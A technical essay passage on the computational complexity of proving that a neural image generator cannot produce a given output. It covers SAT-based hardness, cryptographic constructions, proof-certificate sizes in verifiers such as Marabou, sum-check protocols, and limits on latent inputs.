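The 2026 algorithms don't beat exhaustive search for Circuit-SAT in general, since encoding a circuit as a formula adds variables for its gates. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle and Subercaseaux, 2026) proves a more general result. If a computation takes $t$ steps and may guess bits, a machine that doesn't guess can simulate it in $2^{O(t/\sqrt{\log t})}$ steps. For range membership, the guessing machine would guess the latent vector and run the network, so $t$ is at least the number of weights. With 512 latent bits, a million weights and a hidden constant of 1, the simulation takes about $2^{224{,}000}$ steps, while exhaustive search needs $2^{512}$ evaluations of the network.

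Exhaustive search over $n$ latent bits takes $2^n$ times the number of gates $g$. A certifier might try to replace this product with a sum by analysing the network once and then working only with the latent bits. *Self-Improvement for Circuit-Analysis Problems* (Williams, 2024) shows how powerful such a method would be. Suppose that for every $\varepsilon>0$, some algorithm solved Circuit-SAT in $1{,}000{,}000^n+g^{1+\varepsilon}$ steps. Although the first term is far larger than $2^n$, applying the algorithm to itself would reduce the running time to $(1+\varepsilon)^n+g^{1+\varepsilon}$ for every $\varepsilon>0$. When the paper was published, one reason to doubt that such an algorithm exists was that it would refute ETH. That objection no longer applies, but the algorithm would still go far beyond anything the 2026 methods achieve for circuits of polynomial size.

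### A single unit can be hard

When the latent inputs are bits, range membership can be hard even for a network with no hidden layers. A single unit that outputs $\sum_ia_iz_i$, with the number $t$ as its target, can replace the two-unit Subset Sum network.

Horowitz and Sahni published a method in 1974 that is faster than exhaustive search. It splits the weights into two halves and lists the possible sums of each. With the weights 3, 5, 9 and 14, the first list is 0, 3, 5, 8 and the second is 0, 9, 14, 23. To reach the target 18, the second list would have to contain 18, 15, 13 or 10. It contains none of them, so 18 is unreachable. For $n$ weights, this method takes about $2^{n/2}$ steps, so 60 latent bits require two lists of about a billion sums each.

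The exponent for Subset Sum did not improve for half a century, until an OpenAI paper dated 4 October 2026 lowered it to $0.49n$. *Subset Sum via Partial Match* (Li and Ye, 2026) independently gives a different method with exponent $(1/2-1/450{,}000)n$, which saves a factor of two for every 450,000 latent bits. The algorithms that refuted ETH a few weeks later don't help, even when applied directly rather than through 3-SAT. Strassle and Subercaseaux explain that these algorithms can handle conditions on up to $n^{0.9}$ bits each, provided the conditions involve only a constant times $n$ bits in total. But the Subset Sum unit takes all $n$ bits at once. Splitting the sum into parts would add a partial sum of about $n$ bits for each part, and the number of parts would have to grow with $n$, so the total would exceed the limit.

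SH also gives a lower bound of $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ for Subset Sum, because the textbook reduction from 3-SAT produces a number of weights proportional to the number of variables plus clauses. To claim a lower bound of $2^{cn}$ for some $c>0$, one has to assume it directly.

However, the weights in hard instances are very long. Suppose a unit has 512 latent bits and 24-bit integer weights. It has fewer than $2^{33}$ possible outputs, so a table with one bit for each fits into a gigabyte. A program can find the unit's entire range by going through the weights one at a time and marking every sum that has become possible.

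When the generator has several output pixels, small weights are enough to make the problem hard. Let each pixel be the sum of three latent bits, and let the target be 1 at every pixel. The generator can produce the target if and only if some setting of the latent bits turns on exactly one bit in every triple. Deciding whether such a setting exists is positive 1-in-3-SAT, a version of satisfiability that Brunner and colleagues list among the problems that need more than $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ steps under SH.

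### When almost every target is unreachable

The bounds so far are worst-case, so they do not rule out a certifier that works on nearly every target and fails on a few contrived ones. Cryptographic constructions give networks for which certification fails on nearly every target.

A pseudorandom generator is an efficient function $G$ that stretches $n$ random bits into a longer string, say $2n$ bits, that no efficient program can distinguish from $2n$ truly random bits. A ReLU network can compute such a function using the gate construction. For example, it could treat its latent vector as a 128-bit key for the AES cipher and output the encryptions of two fixed blocks, 256 bits in all.

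At most $2^n$ of the $2^{2n}$ possible outputs are reachable, so a random target is unreachable with probability at least $1-2^{-n}$. Now suppose somebody has a fast certifier that never certifies a reachable target and that succeeds on 1% of random ones. Give it a string $y$ of unknown origin:

- If $y$ came out of the generator, the certifier never certifies it.
- If $y$ is truly random, it certifies $y$ with probability 1%.

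A few hundred strings from the same source are enough to identify the source with near certainty, which breaks the generator. Any success rate of at least 1 over some polynomial in $n$ also breaks it. Hence, if $G$ is pseudorandom, every fast and sound certifier fails on almost all targets, even though almost all of them are unreachable.

This argument depends on soundness. A program that prints "unreachable" for every target is correct on all but a $2^{-n}$ fraction of them, but it is useless as a certifier because it also prints "unreachable" for outputs the network can produce. A reviewer therefore cannot infer from high accuracy on random targets that a certificate is sound.

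The strength of the bound depends on how secure one assumes the generator $G$ to be. The usual assumption is that no polynomial-time attack breaks $G$, which implies that no polynomial-time certifier exists. If one assumes that breaking $G$ takes $2^{cn}$ steps, certification takes about as long. A refutation of ETH would rule out that much security for generators whose output bits each depend on at most a fixed number of latent bits.

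But the average here is over targets, for a network designed to hide its structure. Trained image generators may be much easier to certify. For the two-pixel toy network, comparing the two pixels is enough to certify that it can't produce a given image whose first pixel is smaller than its second. If a generator provably makes only smooth pictures, the same kind of argument rules out nearly all random noise. These examples don't show whether the pictures people want to forbid have such simple certificates.

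### Finding any unreachable output

Sometimes the certifier can choose which output to rule out. For example, someone who wants to mark genuine photographs might look for any pattern that a generator provably can't produce. The general form of this task is the range avoidance problem: given a circuit that turns $n$ bits into more than $n$ bits, find a string outside its range.

A random guess nearly always works if the output is much longer than the input, but it comes without a proof. A deterministic algorithm would supply one, because anyone who trusts the algorithm can rerun it and get the same string. Theorists want such an algorithm because, as *Oblivious Complexity Classes Revisited* (2025) recounts, Korten showed that it would produce many objects that mathematicians know to exist but can't construct, such as the best Ramsey graphs (large graphs without big cliques or big sets of unconnected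 vertices).

*Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (2026) gives the example of a generator whose input describes a small circuit and whose output is that circuit's truth table. For circuits with 20 inputs and at most 10,000 gates, a description takes about 320,000 bits, while the truth table has 1,048,576, so almost every table is unreachable. But certifying that a particular table is unreachable means proving that its function needs more than 10,000 gates, and complexity theorists find lower bounds of this kind very hard to prove.

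There is also evidence that no fast deterministic algorithm exists. Ilango, Li and Williams derived this in 2023 by assuming that NP and coNP differ and that one can scramble programs so securely that two programs of the same size computing the same function become indistinguishable. According to *Hardness of Range Avoidance and Proof Complexity Generators from Demi-Bits* (2025), Chen and Li extended the result to algorithms that may guess, assuming that certain systems of linear equations with random errors are hard to solve even with guessing.

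Some restricted generators may be easier. If each output bit depends on only a few input bits, the difficulty is closely tied to how much longer the output is than the input, as *Cell-Probe Lower Bounds via Semi-Random CSP Refutation* (2025) explains.

### How far to trust these assumptions

Besides ETH and SETH, Chukhin lists the conjecture that deciding whether three of $n$ integers add up to zero takes about $n^2$ steps. In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted it with an algorithm that takes $n^{1.9992}$ steps. The $2^{n/2}$ barrier for Subset Sum was also broken that month.

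Ryan Williams wrote "I believe SETH is false" in *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, a set of slides from about 2014, and called this a minority opinion. His attempts to refute SETH had failed, but they had produced other results. In 2003, for instance, he tried to express CNF-SAT as a triangle search like the one that Abboud and Kumar later used for lattices. This failed for long clauses but gave a $1.74^n$ algorithm for the graph problem Max-Cut. Williams was right about SETH, although the slides don't contain an argument that would have shown this at the time. They do show that the evidence for SETH consisted largely of failed attempts to refute it.

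Strassle and Subercaseaux give a reason to distrust another common argument, that exhaustive search must be optimal when a problem has no structure to exploit. Their general speed-up exists for ordinary programs, but one like it is impossible when programs may consult a black box filled with random answers. An auditor who has a network's weights is not dealing with a black box, so that impossibility result does not carry over to the auditor's problem.

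The remaining assumptions would take very different discoveries to refute:

| Assumption | What it rules out for $n$ latent coordinates | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| P ≠ NP | polynomial time | a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT |
| SH | $2^{n^{0.99}}$ steps, four layers | 3-SAT in $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ steps for some $\varepsilon>0$ |
| CNF-SAT takes about $2^n$ steps | $2^{0.99n}$ steps, four layers of any width | $2^{(1-\varepsilon)n}$ steps for any number of clauses |
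| Circuit-SAT takes about $2^n$ steps | $2^{0.99n}$ steps, deep networks | $2^{(1-\varepsilon)n}$ steps for circuits of every size |
| Pseudorandom generators exist | fast certifiers that succeed on 1% of random targets | a fast attack on every candidate generator |

If P equals NP, all the other assumptions are false too. The assumption about Circuit-SAT is safer than the one about CNF-SAT, since a CNF formula is a special kind of circuit. But under both, as under SETH, exhaustive search is nearly optimal, which makes them riskier than P ≠ NP. The assumption about pseudorandom generators has a different kind of support, because people have spent decades trying to break ciphers such as AES at the sizes used in practice. A successful attack on one cipher would remove the bound only for networks that compute that cipher.

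P ≠ NP is the best basis for a claim about general methods that should survive unexpected new results, and SH is a reasonable one if the claim needs an exponent. Brunner and colleagues allow for SH failing. If somebody solved CNF-SAT in $2^{L^{0.8}}$ steps, one could still conjecture that the power of $L$ can't go below some smaller positive number, and the reduction to networks would carry that number over in place of 1.

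## How long a certificate of unreachability must be

The bounds so far concern how hard it is to decide whether an output is reachable. A developer with a data centre might spend months on that, but an auditor still has to check the result on ordinary hardware. The length of the certificate matters more to the auditor than the time it took to find, since checking it normally means reading all of it.

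A short certificate can still be very hard to find. Suppose a network's latent bits encode two whole numbers $a$ and $b$, the network outputs their product, and only inputs with $a$ between 2 and 80 are permitted. The output 8,633 is then unreachable, and the certificate is the line $8633=89\times97$. Both factors are prime, so no number from 2 to 80 divides 8,633. For the product of two 300-digit primes, the certificate is still a single line that a laptop can check quickly. A developer who chose the two primes already has the certificate, but anyone else would have to factor the product to find it, and RSA encryption relies on that being hard.

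### Short certificates for every output

Proof complexity is the study of how long proofs have to be. Its basic object is a proof system, a polynomial-time program that checks candidate proofs and never accepts a proof of a false statement. According to *Proving Unsatisfiability with Hitting Formulas* (2023), a proof system with polynomial-size proofs for all unsatisfiable formulas exists if and only if NP = coNP.

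The clause networks extend this result to generators. A formula with $n$ variables is unsatisfiable exactly when its four-layer network cannot produce the target $(0,n)$. If every unreachable output had a certificate of polynomial length, every unsatisfiable formula would have one, and NP would equal coNP. Conversely, if NP equals coNP, every unreachable output of a ReLU network in exact arithmetic has a certificate of polynomial length, because range membership is in NP. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about verification in general.

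Most theorists expect NP and coNP to differ, but this is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. If P ≠ NP and NP = coNP, every unreachable output would have a short certificate, although no fast method could always find one. Even if NP and coNP differ, only some unreachable outputs lack short certificates.

### Case splits and multipliers

The toy network from the first section has $h_1=\max(0,z_1+z_2)$, $h_2=\max(0,z_1-z_2)$ and output $(h_1+h_2,\,h_1)$. Both latent coordinates lie between $-1.25$ and $1.25$. The network produces the image $(3,\,1.5)$ only if $h_1=h_2=1.5$.

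A verifier can first replace each ReLU unit by linear inequalities. If the weighted sum $s$ of a unit lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$, its output $h$ satisfies

$$h\ge0,\qquad h\ge s,\qquad h\le\frac{u\,(s-l)}{u-l}.$$

Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, shows that no tighter convex description is possible from $l$ and $u$ alone. Here $l=-2.5$ and $u=2.5$, so the last inequality is $h\le(s+2.5)/2$. Adding it for both units gives $h_1+h_2\le z_1+2.5\le3.75$, which rules out the image $(4,2)$. The inequalities don't rule out $(3,\,1.5)$, because at $z=(1,0)$, where both sums are 1, they allow $h_1=h_2=1.5$ although the real outputs are 1.

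The verifier therefore has to split into cases according to which units are on. The result is a tree with three leaves:

| Leaf | Inequalities that clash | Multipliers | Their sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First unit off | $h_1\le0$, $\;-h_1\le-1.5$ | 1, 1 | $0\le-1.5$ |
| First on, second off | $h_2\le0$, $\;-h_2\le-1.5$ | 1, 1 | $0\le-1.5$ |
| Both on | $-z_1-z_2\le-1.5$, $\;-z_1+z_2\le-1.5$, $\;z_1\le1.25$ | 1, 1, 2 | $0\le-0.5$ |

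In the last row, the multipliers double the third inequality before the inequalities are added. All the variables cancel, leaving a false inequality. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist for every contradictory list of linear inequalities.

At each leaf, Gokavarapu's checker tests that no multiplier is negative, that the left-hand sides cancel, and that the right-hand sides add up to a negative number. It uses exact fractions, so rounding cannot cause errors. It must also confirm that every split covers both states of a ReLU unit. A leaf with $d$ variables never needs more than $d+1$ nonzero multipliers, so a certificate is long mainly when it has many leaves.

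Verifiers use lemmas about individual units to reduce the number of leaves. In the example, an output of 1.5 is possible only if the unit is on. Applying this rule twice leaves only the case in the last row. The proof must then include the lemmas, and the checker needs a fixed list of the rules that may justify them.

### Proof sizes in practice

Isac and colleagues added this kind of proof production to the verifier Marabou. They tested it on ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU units each. Marabou reported that no bad input existed for 113 of 180 queries, and its proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves in total. The checker rejected 77 of these leaves, probably because of rounding errors in Marabou. A slower solver with exact arithmetic, cvc5, then showed that all 77 were contradictory, taking less than 20 seconds for each. Producing the proofs increased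 the running time by 5.7% on average.

Many lemmas in such proofs are unnecessary. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), Isac, Refaeli and colleagues trace which lemmas each contradiction depends on and delete the rest. The table gives averages over the queries that all versions of the program solved. A proof's size is its number of multiplier lists, one for each leaf or lemma.

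| Networks | ReLU units | Size before | Size after | Checking before | Checking after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot navigation | 32 | 25,550 | 8,017 | 0.32 s | 0.11 s |
| Sentence classification | 128 | 55,067 | 10,119 | 5.9 s | 0.96 s |
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 302,021 | 52,890 | 66 s | 7.8 s |
| Handwritten digits | 1,750 | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,633 s | 266 s |

The number of units predicts proof size poorly, partly because the averages leave out queries that were too hard. For the digit networks, checking the original proofs took longer than the verification itself, which averaged 1,278 seconds. Originally, 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries exhausted 16 gigabytes of memory. With dependency tracking alone, none did, although 29 ran out of time.

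The auditor also has to trust the checker. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a checker for Marabou's proofs and a machine-checked argument that its contradiction test is sound. Like the proofs, this argument applies to a mathematical model of the network that uses exact arithmetic.

### Trees that have to be long

*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that Marabou's proofs could be exponentially large in the number of units. For the clause networks, we can show that trees of the kind in the example must sometimes be that large.

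In the four-layer network, the absolute values of the clamped coordinates $v_i$ must add up to $n$. Splitting on the sign of $v_i$ therefore fixes $v_i$ at 1 or $-1$, which sets the variable $x_i$ to true or false. Splits on the other units don't help, because one of the two branches still allows everything that was possible before.

If a branch has set some of the variables and no clause is false yet, the linear inequalities still have a solution, so no multipliers can refute the branch. In this solution, every unset coordinate is 0. Each clause then has at least one of its $k$ literals at 0 or true, so its unit has a weighted sum of at most $k-1$ and outputs 0 as required. For an unset coordinate, the units that compute $\max(v_i,0)$ and $\max(-v_i,0)$ should both output 0, but the inequalities allow each output to be $\tfrac12$, which gives the required sum of 1.

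The tree therefore has to keep setting variables until some clause is false, which takes four leaves for the four-clause formula on two variables. In proof complexity, such a tree is called a tree-like resolution refutation. *Strong ETH Holds for Bounded-Depth Resolution over Parities* (Efremenko and Itsykson, 2025) recounts that Pudlák and Impagliazzo proved a lower bound on the size of these refutations. For every $\varepsilon>0$, some unsatisfiable k-SAT formulas need at least $2^{(1-\varepsilon)n}$ steps. The networks built from these formulas need trees of about the same size. This bound doesn't assume SETH or any other hypothesis, so the refutation of SETH does not affect it.

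A lower bound on certificate length may apply to only one certificate format. Consider a single unit that adds up 101 latent bits and doubles the sum, with 101 as the target. The target is unreachable because every output is even. If a tree fixes one bit at a time and checks each branch with linear inequalities, it can't close a branch until it has set 51 bits to the same value. Every branch is therefore at least 51 splits long, so the tree has at least $2^{51}$ leaves. A tree that may split on the sum needs only two leaves. If the sum is at most 50, the output is at most 100, and if the sum is at least 51, the output is at least 102. *Lower bound on size of branch-and-bound trees for solving lot-sizing problem* (2021) cites other problems with the same gap between the two kinds of tree.

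More general splits don't help with every problem. *Lower Bounds on the Size of General Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Dey, Dubey and Molinaro, 2021) constructs packing, covering and travelling-salesman problems that require exponentially large trees even if each split may use any whole-number combination of the variables. *Sub-Exponential Lower Bounds for Branch-and-Bound with General Disjunctions via Interpolation* (Gläser and Pfetsch, 2023) proves that, with high probability, such trees also need size $2^{n^c}$, for some $c>0$, on random formulas whose clauses have on the order of $\log n$ literals.

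### What the refutation of SETH does to certificates

The algorithms that refuted SETH are deterministic, so the record of a run is a certificate that an auditor can check step by step. For k-SAT formulas with fixed $k$, this certificate has length $2^{o(n)}$, even when the formula needs resolution trees of size $2^{(1-\varepsilon)n}$. But the new certificates are shorter than resolution trees only at the astronomical sizes where the new algorithms become faster than the old ones.

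These certificates also refute the nondeterministic version of SETH, or NSETH, which Carmosino, Gao and colleagues (2015) proposed in *Nondeterministic extensions of the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis and consequences for non-reducibility*. NSETH says that for every $\varepsilon>0$ there is a $k$ for which no proof system lets a checker confirm every unsatisfiable k-SAT formula with $n$ variables in $2^{(1-\varepsilon)n}$ steps, even if finding the proofs can take any amount of time. They thought this plausible partly because of the lower bounds for resolution. But a fast deterministic algorithm can confirm unsatisfiability without a proof, so refuting SETH also refuted NSETH.

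The question of polynomial-length certificates is still open. Subexponential certificates for k-SAT are compatible with NP ≠ coNP.

### Generators designed to resist certification

Fast certifiers fail on almost all targets of a pseudorandom generator, but short certificates may still exist and be hard to find. Proof complexity generators are meant to rule out short certificates too. *The Oracle Derandomization Hypothesis is False (And More) Assuming No Natural Proofs* (2025) defines a proof complexity generator for a given proof system as a circuit $G$ with more output bits than input bits such that, for every string $b$, the statement "$b$ is not in the range of $G$" has no polynomial-length proof in that system.

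The standard candidate is the truth-table generator from the previous section, which takes a description of a small circuit and outputs the circuit's truth table. For circuits with two inputs and at most three AND, OR or NOT gates, the string 0110 is unreachable. It is the truth table of "exactly one of the two inputs is 1", which takes four gates:

$$(a\text{ OR }b)\text{ AND NOT }(a\text{ AND }b).$$

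One can confirm by hand that three gates aren't enough.

Rudich conjectured in 1997 that short proofs of this kind are not generally available for larger circuits. A checker receives a truth table and a proposed certificate, and it must never accept a table that a small circuit can produce, where "small" allows slightly more than polynomially many gates. Rudich conjectured that no polynomial-time checker of this sort can accept half of all tables at every large size, even with the best possible certificates. Almost all tables need large circuits, so if he is right, many unreachable outputs of the truth-table generator have no short certificate.

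*The Oracle Derandomization Hypothesis is False* uses a version of this conjecture to get a single generator that is hard for every proof system. In this version, the circuits may also contain gates that look up values of a random function $g$, which is fixed in advance. If the conjecture holds, then with probability 1 over the choice of $g$, no proof system has short proofs that any string is outside the generator's range, even though almost all strings are.

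The function $g$ is random to guard against a trivial proof system. If a simple program could print one unreachable string for each size, somebody could design a sound proof system that accepts exactly those strings without further argument, so their proofs would be very short. A fixed recipe for the generator would probably allow such a program, whereas a random $g$ has no short description that the program could use. However, using a random function makes the generator huge. If the output is a table of $2^n$ bits, $g$ has $2^{3n}$ entries, which is about a billion for a 1,024-bit output.

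### Certificates that use random checks

Certificates can be much shorter if the auditor may use random numbers and accept a small chance of error. In a Merlin-Arthur proof, the prover sends one message, and the checker then picks random numbers to test it. Williams (2016), in *Strong ETH Breaks With Merlin and Arthur*, proved the following for Boolean circuits with $n$ inputs whose gates take a bounded number of inputs and whose depth grows more slowly than $n$:

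A proof of about $2^{n/2}$ bits can certify how many inputs make the circuit output 1. A checker can test the proof in about $2^{n/2}$ steps using $O(n)$ random bits, with error probability at most 1 over a polynomial in $n$.

"About" here means up to polynomial factors for circuits of polynomial size and logarithmic depth, and up to factors of $2^{o(n)}$ in general. A proof that the number is 0 certifies unreachability.

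The four-clause formula shows how it works. Write each clause as a polynomial, as in the account of OpenAI's algorithm, and multiply the four together to get $P(x_1,x_2)$. Then add up the two possible values of $x_2$ but leave $x_1$ as a variable:

$$f(x_1)=P(x_1,0)+P(x_1,1)=2x_1-2x_1^2.$$

The prover sends the coefficients of $f$. If $f$ is correct, the formula has no satisfying assignment, because $f(0)+f(1)=0$. To test $f$, the checker picks a random number, say 5. The coefficients give $f(5)=10-50=-40$, and evaluating the clauses directly gives $P(5,0)+P(5,1)=-20-20=-40$.

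If the fourth clause is missing, one assignment satisfies the formula, and the correct polynomial is $2x_1-x_1^2$. If the prover tries to hide the solution by sending $2x_1-2x_1^2$, the checker finds $-40$ where the direct calculation gives $-15$. The two polynomials agree only at 0, so a check at a random number from a large range will almost certainly detect the false one.

With $n$ variables, one polynomial encodes the sums for all $2^{n/2}$ settings of the first half, and each direct calculation adds up $2^{n/2}$ settings of the second half. (The real protocol works with remainders modulo a prime or in a similar finite number system, so the numbers stay small.)

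The theorem covers dense networks with a fixed number of layers, which the refutation of SETH did not help with, provided the latent inputs are bits and the weights have fixed precision. It applies because a circuit can add up a unit's inputs in logarithmic depth. But each level of gates can double the degree of the polynomial, and the proof length is proportional to the degree. A circuit of depth 30 could therefore make the proof $2^{30}$ times longer, which would cancel the entire saving for 60 latent bits.

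If the checker can ask several questions in turn, the messages become far shorter. The sum-check protocol starts with the same polynomial $f$. The checker picks 5 as before, but asks the prover for $P(5,x_2)$ as a polynomial in $x_2$ instead of calculating the sum itself. It checks that the values at 0 and 1 add up to $-40$, picks a second random number, and evaluates the clauses once at the two chosen numbers. With $n$ variables there are $n$ rounds, and the checker never has to add exponentially many terms.

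For a 3-SAT formula with 1,000 variables and 4,000 clauses, the prover sends at most 13,000 numbers of about 1,000 bits each, which is less than two megabytes. The protocol needs random questions and tolerates a small chance of error, so it doesn't make NP equal to coNP. The protocol also works for any network with latent bits, once the gate encoding has turned the network and the target into a formula.

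The prover still needs about $2^n$ steps with the standard method. A faster algorithm for counting solutions doesn't automatically reduce this, because the prover needs sums at values such as $x_1=5$, which aren't counts. *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #3SAT* (Goenka and Jhanwar, 2026) showed that the methods behind the refutation of ETH can also be used to calculate these sums. For 3-SAT formulas with a linear number of clauses, this reduces the prover's work to $2^{O(n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ steps.

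Anyone can test Williams's proofs with their own random numbers, even years later. A sum-check exchange convinces only the auditor who took part, because a developer who knew the questions in advance could have made up a recording in which the answers pass every test.

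## Limiting the inputs

Whoever deploys a generator can often limit its inputs by clipping the latent vector, freezing most of its coordinates, or accepting only certain seeds. These limits make the proof easier only if they leave fewer cases to check, and some very small sets of inputs leave as many cases as before.

### Boxes and small balls

Limiting every latent coordinate to between $-1$ and 1 doesn't make the worst case easier. In the hard instances of Duman Keles and Hegde, only the corners of the box this defines matter, so the limit replaces the clamping layers. Guy Katz and colleagues' 2017 proof that verifying networks is NP-hard, which Sälzer and Lange later repaired, also used only inputs between 0 and 1.

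A much smaller box doesn't help either. Suppose the permitted inputs lie within $r$ of some point $c$ in every coordinate. If a network is hard to certify on the box $[-1,1]^n$, feeding it $(z-c)/r$ instead of $z$ gives a network that does the same thing on the small box. The first layer's weights and biases can absorb the subtraction and division, so the new network has the same latent dimension and number of layers. With $r=0.001$, its first-layer weights are 1,000 times larger.

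The problem is just as hard when the latent vector is limited to a Euclidean ball. If $\|z\|_2\le\sqrt n$, then $|z_1|+\dots+|z_n|$ is at most $n$, and it equals $n$ only if every coordinate is 1 or $-1$. The target $(0,n)$ therefore still forces every coordinate to be 1 or $-1$, without any clamping. In a small enough ball, rounding leaves each coordinate only a few floating-point values, but even two values for each of 100 coordinates give $2^{100}$ inputs.

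For a particular network, however, a small box can help a great deal. If the two-pixel toy network is given only inputs within 0.4 of $(1.5,-0.5)$ in each coordinate, $z_1+z_2$ is at least 0.2 and $z_1-z_2$ is at least 1.2, so both hidden units are on throughout the box. The network is linear there, and its first pixel, $2z_1$, is never below 2.2. In general, only units that are on for some inputs in the box and off for others require a case split. If interval arithmetic leaves 20 units undecided, there are at most about a million cases, no matter how many units the network has. In the rescaled hard networks, the larger weights keep the units undecided however small the box is.

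### A few latent coordinates

Reducing the number of latent coordinates makes the worst case easier. Suppose a generator has two latent coordinates and one hidden layer of 100 units. Each unit switches on or off along a line in the plane of inputs. Line $k$ crosses the earlier lines in at most $k-1$ points, which divide it into at most $k$ pieces. Each piece cuts one existing region in two, so 100 lines make at most $1+(1+2+\dots+100)=5{,}051$ regions.

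With $d$ latent coordinates, the lines become hyperplanes. The earlier hyperplanes divide a new one in the same way, but in one dimension fewer. If $R(m,d)$ is the largest possible number of regions for $m$ hyperplanes, this gives the sum already used to count activation patterns:

$$R(m,d)=R(m-1,d)+R(m-1,d-1)=\sum_{j=0}^{d}\binom mj .$$

| Latent dimension $d$ | Regions for 100 units | Time at 1,000 regions a second |
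|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,051 | 5 seconds |
| 3 | 166,751 | 3 minutes |
| 4 | 4,087,976 | 68 minutes |
| 10 | about $1.9\times10^{13}$ | about 600 years |
| 100 | $2^{100}$, or about $1.3\times10^{30}$ | about $4\times10^{19}$ years |

Froese and colleagues spell out the algorithm for networks with several hidden layers. Applied to range membership, it works as follows:

1. On the whole input space, the weighted sum of each first-layer unit is a linear function of $z$. Cut the space along the hyperplanes where these sums are 0.
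2. Within each piece, every first-layer unit is either on or off, so the sums in the second layer are again linear functions of $z$. Cut the piece along their hyperplanes, and use a linear program to discard any part that has no interior.
3. Continue until all the hidden layers are done.
4. For each final region, solve one more linear program to find out whether any permitted $z$ in it produces the target.

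The output layer needs no cuts even if it has ReLU units, because the target already determines their state.

For $\ell$ layers, counting the output layer, the running time is $n^{(\ell-1)d}$ times a polynomial in $N$, where $n$ is the width of the network and $N$ is the number of bits needed to write it down. This is polynomial for fixed $\ell$ and $d$, but each additional hidden layer can subdivide every region. With two latent coordinates and 100 units per layer, two hidden layers allow up to 25.5 million regions and three allow up to $1.3\times10^{11}$. At 1,000 regions a second, going through them all would take up to about seven hours with two hidden layers and four years with three. A trained network may have far fewer regions than these upper limits.

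A developer can also reduce the latent dimension by restricting the inputs. If users may only move a base vector $c$ along two fixed directions $u$ and $v$, the permitted inputs are $z=c+au+bv$. The first layer can absorb $c$, $u$ and $v$, which leaves a network with the two inputs $a$ and $b$. The certificate covers only latent vectors in this plane, so the deployed code has to enforce the restriction.

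A small latent dimension isn't enough if the network is deep. The function $1-|2z-1|$ folds the interval from 0 to 1 in half, and a layer with two ReLU units can compute it. Thirty such layers in a row produce $2^{30}$ linear pieces from a single latent coordinate. Froese and colleagues prove that if depth is unlimited, it is NP-hard to decide whether a network with one input ever gives a positive output. (One more layer can cap the output at a tiny positive value, which turns this into a question about a single target.)

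### Can the dimension leave the exponent?

An algorithm that takes, say, $2^d\cdot N^3$ steps would be much better, since that is manageable for $d=20$, while $N^{20}$ steps is infeasible. Froese and colleagues showed that such an algorithm is unlikely to exist, using a graph problem called Multicolored Clique. Each vertex of a graph has one of $k$ colours, and the task is to find one vertex of each colour so that every two chosen vertices are joined by an edge.

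Their network has one hidden layer and one latent coordinate for each colour. Each vertex is represented by a whole number. The output is a sum of two kinds of terms:

- For each colour, a term reaches its maximum of 1 when that colour's coordinate equals the number of one of its vertices.
- For each pair of colours, a term reaches its maximum of 1 when the sum of the two coordinates belongs to an edge.

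The output can therefore reach $k+\binom k2$ if and only if the graph has a suitable clique. Otherwise it stays at least 1 below that value, so this is a range-membership question with a single target number.

The second kind of term depends only on the sum of two coordinates, so the sum has to identify the two vertices. If the red vertices are 1 and 2 and the blue ones are 3 and 4, a sum of 5 could mean 1 and 4 or 2 and 3. If the blue vertices are 4 and 8 instead, the four sums are 5, 9, 6 and 10, so each sum identifies one pair. Froese and colleagues take the numbers from a Sidon set, a set of whole numbers whose pairwise sums are all different. These numbers need to grow only as the cube of the number of vertices, so the weights stay short.

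The latent dimension equals the number of colours, so a fast algorithm for networks with few latent coordinates would also find small cliques fast. Under ETH, no algorithm finds them in $F(k)\cdot N^{o(k)}$ steps, whatever the function $F$. ETH therefore implied that the exponent of region enumeration is optimal up to a constant factor for networks of fixed depth. The reduction is still correct, but ETH has been refuted, so the bound needs another assumption about cliques.

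The standard candidate is FPT ≠ W[1], the assumption that no algorithm finds cliques of $k$ vertices in $F(k)\cdot N^c$ steps with the same constant $c$ for every $k$. This assumption is consistent with ETH being false. It rules out any running time for range membership in which the exponent of $N$ stays fixed as $d$ grows, such as $2^d\cdot N^3$. But it permits an exponent of $\sqrt d$, which would reduce $N^{100}$ to $N^{10}$ when $d = 100$. For deeper networks, a weaker assumption of the same kind is enough.

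A stronger assumption restores the full bound. Szeider proposed the hypothesis that the grid problem from the discussion of dense layers, known as $k\times k$ Clique, has no algorithm that takes $2^{o(k\log k)}$ steps. Molter explains that this hypothesis again rules out an algorithm for Clique that takes $F(k)\cdot N^{o(k)}$ steps. Making a copy of the graph for each colour extends this result to the coloured version, and from there it carries over to networks. Brunner and colleagues point out that a breakthrough since then on finding $k$-cliques improves only the constant in the exponent, so it does not contradict the hypothesis.

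SH doesn't obviously restore the bound, because the usual translation turns a fast Clique algorithm into a 3-SAT algorithm whose exponent is smaller by a factor that may grow extremely slowly. Such an algorithm would be consistent with SH.

### Running every seed

If the number of permitted inputs is small enough, one can try them all. Suppose a text-to-image service always uses the same prompt and computes its starting noise from a 32-bit seed, which has 4,294,967,296 possible values. A machine that generates 1,000 images a second would take about 50 days to generate every image, and a thousand such machines would take about 72 minutes.

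This works for any architecture, and it avoids the gap between the network on paper and the network on the server, because it runs the deployed code. It can also answer questions about targets that nobody has thought of yet. If the developer stores a 32-byte fingerprint of each image, the whole range fits into 137 gigabytes, and checking whether the service can produce a particular image exactly is a single lookup. (Fingerprints of similar images look unrelated, so near matches need a comparison with the images themselves.)

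For the run to count as a proof, several things must be true of the deployed sampler:

- **The seed determines the image.** This fails if the order of additions can vary, or if the result depends on which other requests are in the same batch.
- **The sampler restarts for every request.** If its random number generator keeps running from one request to the next, the second image starts from noise that may not correspond to any seed.
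- **There are really only $2^{32}$ seeds.** If the service accepts 64-bit seeds, the same run takes 585 million years.
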